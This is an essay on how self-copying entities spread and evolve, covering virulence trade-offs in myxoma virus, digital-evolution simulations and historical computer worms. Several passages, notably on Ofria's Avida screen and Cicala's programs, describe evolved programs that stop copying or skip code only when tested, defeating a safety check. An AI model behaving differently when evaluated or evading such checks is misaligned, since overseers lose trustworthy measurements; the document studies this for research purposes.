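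Biologists once thought diseases would evolve towards harmlessness, because a virus that kills its host also destroys the place where it multiplies. According to *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* (2014), that view was challenged in the mid-20th century, when researchers began to consider competition between strains of the same disease.

They compare strains by the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when all the other hosts are susceptible. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, give it for a simple disease as

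R₀ = βS/(μ + ν + γ)

- β is the transmission rate, which is the rate of contact between infected and susceptible hosts multiplied by the chance that a contact passes on the infection.
- S is the density of susceptible hosts.
- μ is the rate at which hosts die of other causes.
- ν is the extra death rate due to the infection. Models usually call this virulence.
- γ is the rate at which infected hosts clear the infection.

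The numerator, βS, is the number of new infections an infected host causes per day, and 1/(μ + ν + γ) is the average number of days an infection lasts. A disease dies out if R₀ is below 1.

If β and ν were independent, the best strain would spread easily and do no harm. Under the trade-off hypothesis, they are linked because a parasite that multiplies more inside its host both spreads more easily and does more damage. The table compares three hypothetical strains with μ + γ = 0.04 per day.

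| Strain | New infections per day (βS) | Extra death rate per day (ν) | Average duration | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 days | 2.0 |
| Intermediate | 0.2 | 0.04 | 12.5 days | 2.5 |
| Severe | 0.4 | 0.16 | 5 days | 2.0 |

The intermediate strain has the highest R₀ because transmission only doubles each time the death rate quadruples. If transmission quadrupled too, the severe strain would cause 0.8 new infections per day, its R₀ would be 4, and even deadlier strains would have a higher R₀. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* (2021) states the general rule that selection favors intermediate virulence when the gains in transmission level off, and maximum virulence when transmission rises in proportion to virulence.

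However, R₀ counts new infections per infection, not per day. While susceptible hosts are plentiful, the number of infections grows at a rate of βS − (μ + ν + γ). The severe strain then doubles every 3.5 days and the intermediate one every 5.8, so the severe strain pulls ahead at first. It loses its lead as susceptible hosts run out, because the mild and severe strains stop growing when half are left, while the intermediate one keeps growing until only 40% are left. The intermediate strain therefore excludes the others in the long run, but a new epidemic may do most of its damage before that happens.

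The theory is better developed than the evidence for it. Cressler and colleagues found surprisingly few direct demonstrations of the trade-off, and noted that experiments seldom measure the rates in the equation. There is strong support for the prediction that parasites become milder when more of their transmission is from parent to offspring, since they then need the host to survive and reproduce. Several experiments have shown this. The evidence is mixed on whether parasites that survive longer outside a host are more virulent, as they should be if they lose less when the host dies. In a comparison of 16 human respiratory diseases, pathogens that lasted longer outside the body killed a larger share of patients, but in a comparison of 16 viruses of bacteria, the more virulent ones survived less well outside the host.

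### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The most famous test of these ideas began as pest control. Myxoma virus causes only a mild skin tumor in its natural host, a South American rabbit, but it kills European rabbits, which had become a major pest in Australia. Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015) describe in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* how scientists infected wild rabbits at five sites in 1950. The virus spread poorly and seemed to die out, but it reappeared that December and swept across southeastern Australia, helped by floods that let mosquitoes breed in normally dry country.

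The original strain of myxoma virus killed about 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, usually within two weeks. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* (Kerr, Ghedin and colleagues, 2012) reports that slightly milder strains had taken over within two years. These still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits, but more slowly, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. For the next thirty years, most strains killed between 70% and 95%. Researchers measured these death rates in laboratory rabbits, whose resistance had not changed, so the decline reflects a change in the virus.

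Mosquitoes spread the virus best from laboratory rabbits infected with strains that killed 50–70% of their hosts. The deadliest strain killed rabbits too soon, and the rabbits' immune systems quickly controlled the mildest strain tested. In an experiment with fleas, rabbits that recovered were poor sources of infection, and the best sources were those that stayed sick for several weeks and then died. According to *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* (2008), Anderson and May used the Australian data to calculate that the virus's fitness peaked at an intermediate level of virulence. In their analysis, the deadlier strains would have caused longer infections if they had not so often killed the rabbit first.

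Strains in the wild were nevertheless deadlier than the ones that mosquitoes spread best in the laboratory, probably because wild rabbits were evolving resistance. At Lake Urana, the share of rabbits killed by a standard strain fell from 90% to 26% over seven yearly epidemics. A strain that spread best among laboratory rabbits would have been too mild to spread as well among these more resistant ones.

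An unplanned repeat of the experiment began in 1952, when a French landowner infected two rabbits with a different strain. The virus spread across western Europe despite strenuous efforts to stop it. Milder viruses and resistant rabbits evolved there too, though at different speeds.

Myxoma virus kept evolving after the milder strains with which textbook accounts often end. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) describes strains from the 1990s that caused a new form of the disease, in which the immune system collapsed. Some killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original strain had. Kerr and colleagues interpret this as an adaptation to growing resistance in wild rabbits. They also warn against comparing the virulence grades of modern strains directly with those from earlier studies, because the modern viruses cause death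 in a different way.

Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, question whether the virus and the rabbits were in a strict arms race. They found that resistance rose quickly for ten years, barely changed for the next ten to fifteen, and rose again after Australia introduced rabbit fleas to spread the virus. A change in how the virus spread may therefore explain part of the rabbits' apparent response to the virus itself. Nobody has measured the rabbits' resistance since the mid-1990s.

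Selection for spread made the virus less harmful in this case, but it still killed most of the rabbits it infected. Selection then favored a more harmful virus when the rabbits changed.

### How far the comparison with software holds

Of these biological findings, the ease of copying applies most directly to software. Orgel and Crick attributed selfish DNA to the fact that DNA is easy to copy and sits in cells that have to copy DNA anyway. Computers also copy files all the time, and the operating system handles most of the copying. Like the Qβ RNA, variants of a self-spreading program could therefore lose almost everything not needed for copying and still spread. A program that uses hardly any memory or processor time gives the machine's owner little reason to remove it, just as a short piece of selfish DNA burdens the cell too little for selection to remove it quickly.

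The virulence trade-off applies to software only for some kinds of harm. A program that crashes its host machine can't copy itself from there, so variants that crash fewer machines should spread more. Selection doesn't act against stealing data if the theft doesn't lead anyone to remove the program. Selection for milder variants also takes time. The milder myxoma strains needed about two years to become dominant, and a program that reached most of its potential hosts within a day would leave almost no time for such selection.

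The changes in Qβ RNA and myxoma virus began as accidental mutations, whereas most new variants of a program come from deliberate edits. Once the Qβ RNA had lost its genes, nothing in the tube could restore them, but a programmer can restore a deleted function from an old version in minutes. A programmer can also add a harmful function that random mutation would be very unlikely to produce.

Software defenses can also improve by design. Rabbits became resistant because the susceptible ones died, which took about seven generations at Lake Urana. A software company can instead write one fix and send it to every machine, although owners may be slow to install it.

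In a breeder scenario, people can also select with foresight, rejecting a variant because of what they expect it to do later. Australians never had that much control over myxoma virus. They wanted a deadly virus and kept releasing virulent strains for years after 1950, but mosquitoes determined which strains spread from rabbit to rabbit, and the milder ones took over.

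## Experiments with self-copying programs in closed simulations

Researchers who run self-copying programs in a simulation can restart it with one rule changed and list every ancestor of a program. Scientists could not restart the myxoma epidemic this way or list every ancestor of a strain. In a simulation, researchers can also check exactly what each program was able to do and when its descendants lost that ability.

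### Why these programs cannot spread

Researchers usually contain self-copying programs by running them on a simulated computer. The biologist Thomas Ray explained this precaution when he introduced Tierra in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). Tierra's programs are written for a computer that exists only in software. An ordinary program, the simulator, reads their instructions one at a time and applies each one to a simulated memory. The real computer treats the self-copying programs as "nothing more than data", and Ray considered them no more dangerous than a word processor's text file. If someone sent one to another machine, it would be a file that nothing there could run.

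Ray's most urgent reason for this design was safety. Programs that evolved in the code of real machines might turn into viruses or worms, and these would be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. He also doubted that real machine code could evolve much, because a random change nearly always breaks it. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, and its programs find places in memory by searching for a matching pattern instead of using a numerical address. Both features make it more likely that a changed program still works.

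Some later simulations use the instructions of real processors, so the simulator has to confine the programs. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) used the instructions of the Z80, a simple microprocessor, in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. Each pair of programs had 64 bytes of simulated memory, and the simulator converted any address outside that space into one inside it.

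Researchers choose languages in which programs evolve easily, so the speed of evolution in these simulations is weak evidence of how fast ordinary software would evolve. Ray thought that the viruses and worms of 1991 could replicate but not evolve. The simulations are better evidence of which variants spread once they exist, since that doesn't depend on whether a copying error or a programmer produced them.

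### Tierra

Ray started Tierra with one hand-written program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000. The program measured its own length, obtained a free block of that size, copied itself into the block and set the copy running. It could do nothing else, and the simulation assigned no task or score. The programs took turns to run. Once they filled 80% of the memory, the simulator began deleting them, starting with those that were oldest or had made the most errors. Copying errors altered one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. A program could read and run its neighbors' code but could not overwrite it.

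About 375 copies filled the available memory, and parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed. Ray traced one parasite to a single altered bit. The original program marked its end with a short pattern, and the mutation created the same pattern in the middle, just before the copying routine. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but they could run the copying routine of a nearby intact program, and they had only 45 instructions to copy instead of 80.

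The parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them for space and time. When Ray switched off mutation and put the two types together, their numbers rose and fell in cycles. As hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach. Their failed attempts to find one counted as errors, so the simulator deleted the parasites, and the hosts recovered.

With mutation switched on, 79-instruction programs appeared that the 45-instruction parasite could not exploit for long. They dominated some runs for long periods, although a 51-instruction parasite occasionally overcame their resistance. Ray also found hyperparasites, which let a parasite use their copying routine but replaced its record of its own location and size with theirs. From then on, the parasite's processor time went into copying the hyperparasite. Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct. The remaining populations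 were so uniform that 61-instruction programs could spread even though they reproduced only beside others like themselves. Then 27-instruction cheats invaded by sitting between two of these programs and capturing the processor time that passed between them.

Ray mostly describes particular programs and runs rather than counting outcomes, so his account is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. He did directly compare one community with and without a parasite. Starting with programs of 20 different lengths and no mutation, he found 8 lengths left after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 lengths were left after 35 million instructions, including the parasite's. The parasite therefore kept a few successful hosts from driving out the rest.

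Whether a copying objective favored short or long programs depended on how Ray divided processor time. When every program got turns of the same length, short programs finished copying sooner and tended to outcompete longer ones, much as short RNA did in the Spiegelman group's test-tube experiments. When Ray favored long programs instead, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. When he made processor time proportional to length, programs stayed near 80 instructions for a long time, then suddenly grew to between 400 and 800 within one or two million executed instructions. Ray kept the error rate per instruction the same as programs grew, so longer programs were harder to copy accurately. Two communities died out after their programs had become so long that few, if any, could copy themselves without errors.

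The original program in Tierra only copied itself, so the copying routine was the only important function its descendants could lose, and they lost it when a neighbor could supply it. Ray (1995) suggested that people might insert application code into such programs and let evolution make the code more efficient. Under Tierra's rules, though, application code would only slow down copying unless it happened to help with it.

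### Paying programs to do useful work

Avida, a later simulation, rewards programs for useful work. Its programs also copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space, but a program that reads two numbers from its environment and outputs the correct result of a logic operation on them gets extra processor time, which lets it copy itself faster.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how complex functions evolve. They rewarded nine operations with faster execution. The easiest doubled a program's speed. The hardest, EQU, which compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match, multiplied it by 32. A program could collect each reward once in its life, and the rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine operations ran about 34 million times as fast as one that performed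 none. Programs also received processor time in proportion to their length, so extra code did not automatically put them at a disadvantage.

Every population began with a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but could not perform any logic operations. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded all nine logic operations, the most complex one, EQU, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, EQU evolved in 124 of 360 populations, and the difference was not statistically significant. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations.

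The biggest reward therefore had no effect without smaller ones. Selection can only favor a function that some program already performs, and a program that does no logic is many mutations away from EQU. Selection could favor programs that performed simpler operations, and their descendants could reuse that code to perform EQU. No single simpler operation was essential, since each was missing from the parent of at least one of the 23 programs that first performed EQU.

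In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced most closely, the operation EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step from the original program. The mutation just before it had disabled a simpler operation and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting version. But when the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that performed EQU, the program could no longer perform it.

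That program had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. A function that depends on so much code should be easy to lose, and EQU probably would have been lost without a reward. It lasted to the end of the experiment because programs that lost it copied much more slowly than those that kept it. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU in the different populations, 13 made the copying process less efficient. Without the reward for EQU, 20 of the 23 would have reduced fitness, so in most cases the mutation was beneficial only because of the reward.

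### The programs that stopped copying during a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers. Ofria was studying how programs evolve to withstand frequent mutations, and he tried to separate this from improvements in copying speed by preventing selection for faster copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

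Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These programs seemed not to replicate in the test, so the system kept them, and back in the main population they copied faster than their parents.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Programs now randomly varied whether they performed the tasks that earned them processor time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had an even chance of seeming slow in the test. If it passed, it could then use the task to copy faster.

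Testing each mutant more times would have caught more of them. Only about one in a thousand coin-tossing mutants would pass ten independent tests. But a large population produces mutants continually, and the system tested a program only when it mutated. A single mutant that passed could therefore fill the population with exact copies that were never tested. Stricter testing would also favor mutants that performed the task less often, or that responded to some other difference between the two environments.

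The successful solution tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleted any program as soon as it would have copied itself faster than its ancestors, so programs no longer had a separate test to respond to.

As in Harris's model, no program had to intend to deceive. Stopping at those particular inputs spread only because the test deleted programs that did not stop. Selection favors any heritable trait that gets a program through such a test, including one that makes the test uninformative. A test result is therefore more trustworthy for programs that have never faced the test than for those whose ancestors survived it for a thousand generations. Keeping the test inputs secret would not have helped Ofria, because the programs needed no advance knowledge of the test.

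This is one researcher's account, and it omits the number of runs that behaved this way. Ofria could measure every program in the population and knew its ancestry, which is rarely possible outside simulations.

### Parasites and slower copying

Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, found that a copying reward can produce slower copying as well as faster copying. In their simulation, Stringmol, a program copies whichever neighbor it binds to, not itself. Parasites can be very short because they lack copying code, so other programs copy them quickly.

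In earlier versions of Stringmol, any program could meet any other, and parasites soon drove everything extinct. Hickinbotham and colleagues put the programs on a grid of 12,500 cells where they could meet only their neighbors. Parasites appeared almost immediately, and 12 of the 20 runs still died out before reaching the planned two million time steps. In the other eight, the parasites destroyed the replicators around them but left empty space that surviving replicators could recolonize. *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation* (Colizzi and Hogeweg, 2016) describes a simpler grid model in which parasites also caused local extinctions without destroying the whole population.

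In the surviving Stringmol runs, the replicators evolved ways to delay copying. Before copying its neighbor, a replicator would overwrite itself with its own code, which changed nothing unless an error occurred. Suppose a replicator has 60 symbols, a parasite has 20, and copying takes one step per symbol. The parasite is copied three times as fast. Adding 60 steps before each copy raises the times to 120 and 80 steps, so the parasite is copied only 1.5 times as fast. In Colizzi and Hogeweg's model, parasites similarly evolved to be weaker when copying took longer. In Stringmol, the self-overwriting also roughly doubled the mutation rate.

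Replicators then evolved checks on what they copied. In the run that Hickinbotham and colleagues analyzed in most detail, a replicator handed control to its neighbor partway through copying and continued only if the neighbor's code returned control. Short parasites lacked the code to do this. New parasites that passed the check soon appeared. Most were damaged offspring of the replicators and had inherited the necessary code from them. The replicators evolved further checks, and eventually only 323 of 5,671 reactions involved a parasite.

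Once parasites were rare, the checks took time and brought almost no benefit. Replicators lost the checks and became shorter, and then parasites returned. Relying on selection to maintain a protection against a rare danger would therefore be risky, because the protection can disappear while it is working well.

### Self-replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra, Avida and Stringmol all began with a hand-written replicator. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) instead began with random data, a simulated "soup" of 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every round, or epoch, the simulation joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and then separated the halves. Programs could rewrite themselves and their partners, but the simulation had no task, no score and no built-in way to copy a program.

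Self-replicators took over the soup in about 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. A working replicator planted in a random soup took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. A lone replicator often fails because the program it is paired with may run first and destroy it. Without planting, a takeover happened within 128 epochs in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so few of the replicators could have been present at the start. When random mutation was turned off, takeovers happened in about half of the runs, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

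*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team at Google, revised that conclusion. The 2024 experiments could detect replicators only after they had taken over. Knierim and colleagues built a detector that could identify a single replicator by running a program through five successive rounds of copying, with random data as its partner. The soup of interacting programs produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Random sampling took about 29 million, but only about 450,000 when the researchers drew half of the bytes from the language's working instructions. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, but it is necessary for a takeover, because a program that never interacts with another can't spread.

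Both studies suggest that copying can come to dominate a population even when no objective rewards it. They give less reason to expect replicators to appear by accident on ordinary computers, because every program in the soup could overwrite its partner, which operating systems normally prevent. The results also depended on the programming language. In one language where a single byte could copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no replicators arise in another language, whose shortest known replicator was 60 bytes long, or in a variant with a 25-byte replicator. Replicators spread readily in both languages once the researchers had planted one.

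How fast a replicator spreads also depends on which programs can meet. If any program can meet any other, the time to take over half the soup grows with the logarithm of the soup's size, so a soup of a million programs takes about twenty doublings. On a square grid where programs meet only their neighbors, the time is proportional to the length of a side, which is 1,000 programs in a soup of a million.

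### Copying and problem-solving in the same program

Cicala and colleagues started with random programs and rewarded those that did useful work. They divided 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each among 32 grids, or niches, each with its own polynomial to calculate, such as n² + n. The simulation tested programs on three inputs before they could interact. A program that gave three correct answers interacted with its partner with a probability of up to 1, and one that failed with a probability of 0.3. To replicate during an interaction, a program still had to contain code that copied it over its partner. Most experiments used 100 runs of a million epochs for each setting.

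Self-replication and problem-solving evolved together from random programs. Replicators soon overwrote programs that solved their problem but couldn't copy themselves. Replicators that solved their problem had more chances to copy themselves, so the most successful lines usually did both.

The two abilities also competed for space. The earliest common replicators needed all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of problems the population could solve fell as they spread. A more compact type later took over, with a copying mechanism that needed only a few bytes. This left room for other code, and the number of solved problems recovered and went on to rise. The compact type also survived mutations better, so it took over even in runs without problems to solve, but more slowly. When Cicala and colleagues disabled the instructions it relied on, another compact mechanism evolved and took over consistently.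 Without problems to solve, that second takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs. (The runs without problems also let every program interact freely, so they differed from the others in more than the task.)

Cicala and colleagues normally gave a successful program a lower chance of interacting the more steps it used in the test. Larger penalties made programs stop sooner, usually as soon as they had the answer, without changing how often solutions evolved. In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently in the test and in real interactions. The cue was a stored number that was always zero in an interaction and almost never zero in a test. When the number was not zero, some programs stopped early and some skipped their copying code. Larger penalties made stopping only in the test more common.

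This resembles Ofria's case, except that these programs did solve the problems and were only saving steps. Someone checking during the test whether such a program could replicate might have concluded that it couldn't. The two simulations were built for different purposes, but programs in both evolved to use an accidental difference between the test and normal running, so Ofria's result looks less like a peculiarity of one experiment.

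The hard problems also needed intermediate steps, as EQU had. Runs with completely separate niches solved only the simplest type of polynomial. When 5% of partners came from anywhere in the population, solutions to easy problems could spread to niches with harder ones, and the runs solved many more problems. Drawing half of the partners from anywhere gave worse results on the harder problems than drawing 5%. Cicala and colleagues also gave single problems to separate populations 32 times the size of a niche, which solved at most 15 of the simplest problems. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference, so it evidently could not replace solutions to related problems.

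### When useful functions survived

As the arithmetic of selection predicts, useful functions lasted in these simulations when the reward for them outweighed the disadvantage of carrying them, and in the successful experiments the reward was large. Performing even the easiest operation in Avida doubled a program's speed, enough to support a function that takes up to half of its computation. Passing the test in Cicala and colleagues' standard setup made an interaction at least 2.3 times as likely. Few owners of real computers could give a program a comparable advantage for sorting their files, and even if they could, a copy on somebody else's machine would not depend on it.

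Cheating was also unusually difficult. Avida rewarded an answer only if all 32 digits were correct, and an incorrect program would rarely guess three values of a polynomial. These experiments show that selection can preserve functions that a computer can check exactly, but they did not test functions that are harder to check, such as giving sound advice.

Programs lost functions when a neighbor supplied them, such as the copying routine in Tierra, or when the danger they guarded against became rare, as in Stringmol. They also lost problem-solving code when copying took up all their space. Ofria's screen is the closest thing in these experiments to a safety restriction, because it was meant to keep copying below the rate that selection favored. Selection acted against it from the start, and it worked only when Ofria enforced it on the whole population as the programs ran.

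Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the simulator copied the programs. The problems, the test and the niches were the same, but programs no longer needed copying code, so errors in that code could not damage their offspring. These programs solved more of the hard problems than the self-replicating ones, but by a narrower range of routes. If the aim is useful work, it therefore seems better to let the system that runs the programs copy them. Such programs also don't need copying code, which might work elsewhere.

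## The record of computer worms on real networks

Worms are the best evidence of what self-copying programs do outside a simulation, because most of a worm's code serves to spread it and some worms do nothing else. The evidence is rougher than that from Tierra or Avida, because nobody could rerun an outbreak with one rule changed and researchers had to reconstruct each outbreak from whatever traffic they had recorded. People also wrote the worms described here, chose their goals and edited them to make new versions, so the worms did not evolve. They are useful evidence of how fast copies spread and how the spreading affects other people's machines, but poor evidence of what selection would do to a worm that varied by itself.

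### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on the evening of November 2, 1988. A friend later said Morris only wanted to see if it could be done, and Morris said he had not meant it to be destructive. The worm caused damage because of how often Morris had programmed it to copy itself.

Morris originally planned for the worm to check whether a machine already had a copy, and to leave it alone if it did. But he worried that administrators would protect their machines by making them falsely report an infection, so he had the worm install another copy 14% of the time even if the machine reported one. If the worm reached an infected machine 70 more times, the machine would end up running about ten extra copies. Each copy slowed the machine further, until nobody could use it.

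Selection could produce the same behavior without a designer. Once administrators start faking signs of infection to keep a worm out, a variant that ignores those signs leaves more copies than one that skips machines showing them, even though the resulting repeat infections overload the machines.

Most accounts say that the worm infected about 6,000 machines. The programmer Paul Graham says he was there when people came up with this number, after someone guessed that there were about 60,000 computers on the internet and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who helped fight the worm, surveyed the network and counted 2,000 infected computers within fifteen hours, so the usual figure may be about three times too high. Stoll estimated that the worm cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

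Removing the worm often took two days, and regional networks disconnected from one another for several days to keep cleaned machines from being reinfected. The worm's main program ran on only two families of computers. Stoll thought it would have disabled all 50,000 machines on the network if they had all used the same operating system.

### Code Red

By 2001, researchers had a better way to count infections. Large blocks of internet addresses have no computers behind them, so a machine that sends traffic to them is probably looking for victims. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) used records of such traffic in *Code-Red* and found that the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on July 19, 2001. Most of the victims were home and small-business users, although large corporations got most of the attention. Moore and colleagues also warn that counting addresses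 becomes inaccurate over periods longer than a day, because many machines change their address.

The worm they measured was a second version. The first appeared about a week earlier and contained a mistake that made its copies repeat one another's infection attempts. *Computer Virus Propagation Models* reports that the number of infected machines therefore grew by a steady amount instead of doubling. The second version fixed this mistake in the copying machinery and added a payload, a new D in von Neumann's terms, that attacked a White House website.

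The repaired version spread far more widely than the original, as a theory of selection would predict, but the improvement was a deliberate edit, not a copying error.

The second version stopped spreading at midnight on July 20, as its writer had programmed it to, and began the attack. It started spreading again on August 1 and reached about 275,000 machines. Serazzi and Zanero think the number was lower because some owners had installed a fix in the meantime. Restarting a machine removed the worm, but the machine could be infected again unless it had the fix.

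### The epidemic model

In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White adapted models of biological epidemics to computer viruses, work that Xu, Lu and Xu (2012), in *Push- and Pull-based Epidemic Spreading in Networks*, credit with starting the study of how such programs spread. In the simplest version, every machine is either infected or susceptible, and every machine has the same number of connections. Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij (2009), in *Virus Spread in Networks*, give an equation equivalent to

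di/dt = βk·i(1 − i) − δi

- i is the share of machines that have the infection, and di/dt is the rate at which that share changes.
- β is the infection rate, the rate at which an infected machine passes the infection along one connection.
- k is the number of connections each machine has.
- δ is the removal rate. An infection lasts 1/δ on average before someone removes it.

The number of new infections depends on how many machines can pass on the infection and how many are left to catch it, so the first term includes both i and (1 − i). The second term subtracts the machines that people clean.

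When an outbreak begins, almost every machine is susceptible, so 1 − i is close to 1. The infection then grows only if βk is greater than δ. This is the epidemic threshold, and βk/δ corresponds to R₀ in disease models. Above the threshold, the infected share settles at 1 − δ/(βk). Suppose an infected machine would infect one other every two days in a fully susceptible network, and owners take four days on average to clean it. The infected share then settles at half of the machines. If owners take a day and a half on average instead, the infection dies out.

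A cleaned machine in this model can catch the infection again, just as restarted machines could during the Code Red outbreak. If cleaning also makes machines immune, an outbreak eventually ends even when it starts above the threshold, because it runs out of machines to infect.

Removal makes little difference to a worm that spreads much faster than people can respond. Without the removal term, the equation becomes da/dt = Ka(1 − a), where a is the infected share of the vulnerable machines and K is the number of others that each infected machine infects per unit of time at the start. Its solution is an S-shaped curve,

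a = 1/(1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

where t is time and T is the moment when half of the vulnerable machines have the worm. Growth is close to exponential at first and fastest at T. It then slows because more and more attempts reach machines that already have the worm.

Serazzi and Zanero report that this curve fits Code Red well, with K between 1.6 and 1.8 per hour. These values correspond to doubling times of 26 and 23 minutes. Accounts of Code Red usually give 37 minutes, so these figures are only approximate. To keep Code Red below the threshold at K = 1.8, defenders would have had to clean each machine within about 33 minutes of its infection, on average.

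The pattern of connections also matters. Kephart and White tried several kinds of network, and *Identifying Key Cyber-Physical Terrain (Extended Version)* (2017) reports that they found a sharp threshold in many cases. Infections spread more slowly and were more likely to die out where machines had few connections. Van Mieghem and colleagues credit an earlier team with extending the threshold to networks of any shape. That team's proof was approximate, so Van Mieghem's team derived the result rigorously for a model that replaces random infection rates with their averages. In this model, an infection persists if β/δ is greater than 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which machines connect to which. λ is never smaller than the average number of connections per machine, and a few very well-connected machines can make it much larger.

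APS Physics' *Internet Plagues Spread Rapidly* describes an argument from 2001 that computer viruses are almost impossible to eliminate because a single server can pass one to many computers at once. Van Mieghem and colleagues doubt that this makes the internet special, since the formula suggests that other large networks are vulnerable too. They also point out that the threshold results from the averaging. In an exact model with a finite number of machines, every infection eventually dies out by chance, but above the threshold this can take so long that it never happens in practice.

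Early data suggested that most viruses did not get far. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) reports that only a small fraction of known viruses had turned up in real incidents, partly because many were below the threshold. Even the successful ones spread more slowly than exponential growth would predict, probably because people mostly exchanged software within small groups. Kephart, White and Chess (1993), in *Computers and epidemiology*, likewise found that many viruses failed to thrive. Famous outbreaks are therefore a biased sample, and anyone who judged by Code Red would overestimate how far a typical self-copying program spreads. (The internet later made connections much less local, so the figures from 1993 may not describe later programs.)

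### Slammer

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer began to spread on January 25, 2003, and that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, reports that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected machines, but this is a minimum because errors in the worm's code kept some copies from contacting the addresses they were monitoring.

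Slammer was 376 bytes long, about a tenth the size of Code Red, and had no payload. Like the RNA in the test-tube experiment by Mills and colleagues, it contained little besides what it needed to get copied. The RNA had lost its other functions through selection, whereas Slammer's writer never included any.

The worm nevertheless did a lot of harm. Each copy sent out more copies as fast as its machine and connection allowed, which filled network links and crashed some routers. Airlines canceled flights, cash machines failed, and emergency operators in Bellevue, Washington, could not use their data-entry terminals. These systems failed because they shared a network with the worm, which had no code targeting them. In much the same way, ordinary jobs lose processor time when they share a machine with many copies of a program.

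Slammer's initial K was about 0.08 new infections per infected machine per second, so defenders would have had to clean machines within an average of 12 seconds of infection to stop the worm. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. Moore and colleagues found that this relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

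On the S-shaped curve, a worm this fast would go from one infected machine to 90% of 75,000 machines in just under three minutes. Slammer followed the curve closely at first. After about three minutes, its copies were making more than 55 million attempts per second, and growth slowed because many network links were full. Copies on newly infected machines then added less to the spread because they had to share the links with older copies. Slammer slowed before it ran short of machines to infect, which was what had slowed Code Red.

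Serazzi and Zanero argue that Slammer's spread slowed less than the measurements suggest. They modeled the internet as separate networks joined by links of limited capacity. The worm spread freely inside each network, and full links delayed its spread between networks without stopping it. When the model also let overloaded links fail, the number of infection attempts visible to an outside observer leveled off abruptly, as it had in the real data. The real measurements recorded attempts, not infections, so part of the apparent slowdown may be due to fewer attempts reaching the monitors.

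A variant of Slammer that left networks usable might have given people less reason to remove it, but the outbreak was too short for selection to favor such a variant, even if one had existed.

This speed also makes uncommon software less protective than it might seem. In the epidemic model, K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. With 20,000 of them instead of 75,000, a worm like Slammer would double every 32 seconds and reach 90% of them in about nine minutes. Moore and colleagues more cautiously estimated that it would infect them in under an hour.

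Slammer was easy to notice because it was disruptive. Moore and colleagues thought that if it had spread for only ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. Historical records are therefore likely to omit quiet worms as well as unsuccessful ones. Nobody knows how many quiet worms there have been, so it is hard to say which omission biases the record more.

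### Who released the major worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023. The list comes from the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, who included an attack if it affected a significant number of companies and a public source put the damage above $800 million. Thirteen of the worms date from 1999 to 2004. Lone hobbyists or professionals released eight of these, though five of those attributions are uncertain. A more capable group released one, and nobody knows who released the other four. Criminal groups released the two worms of 2007 and 2008, and states released the two of 2017.

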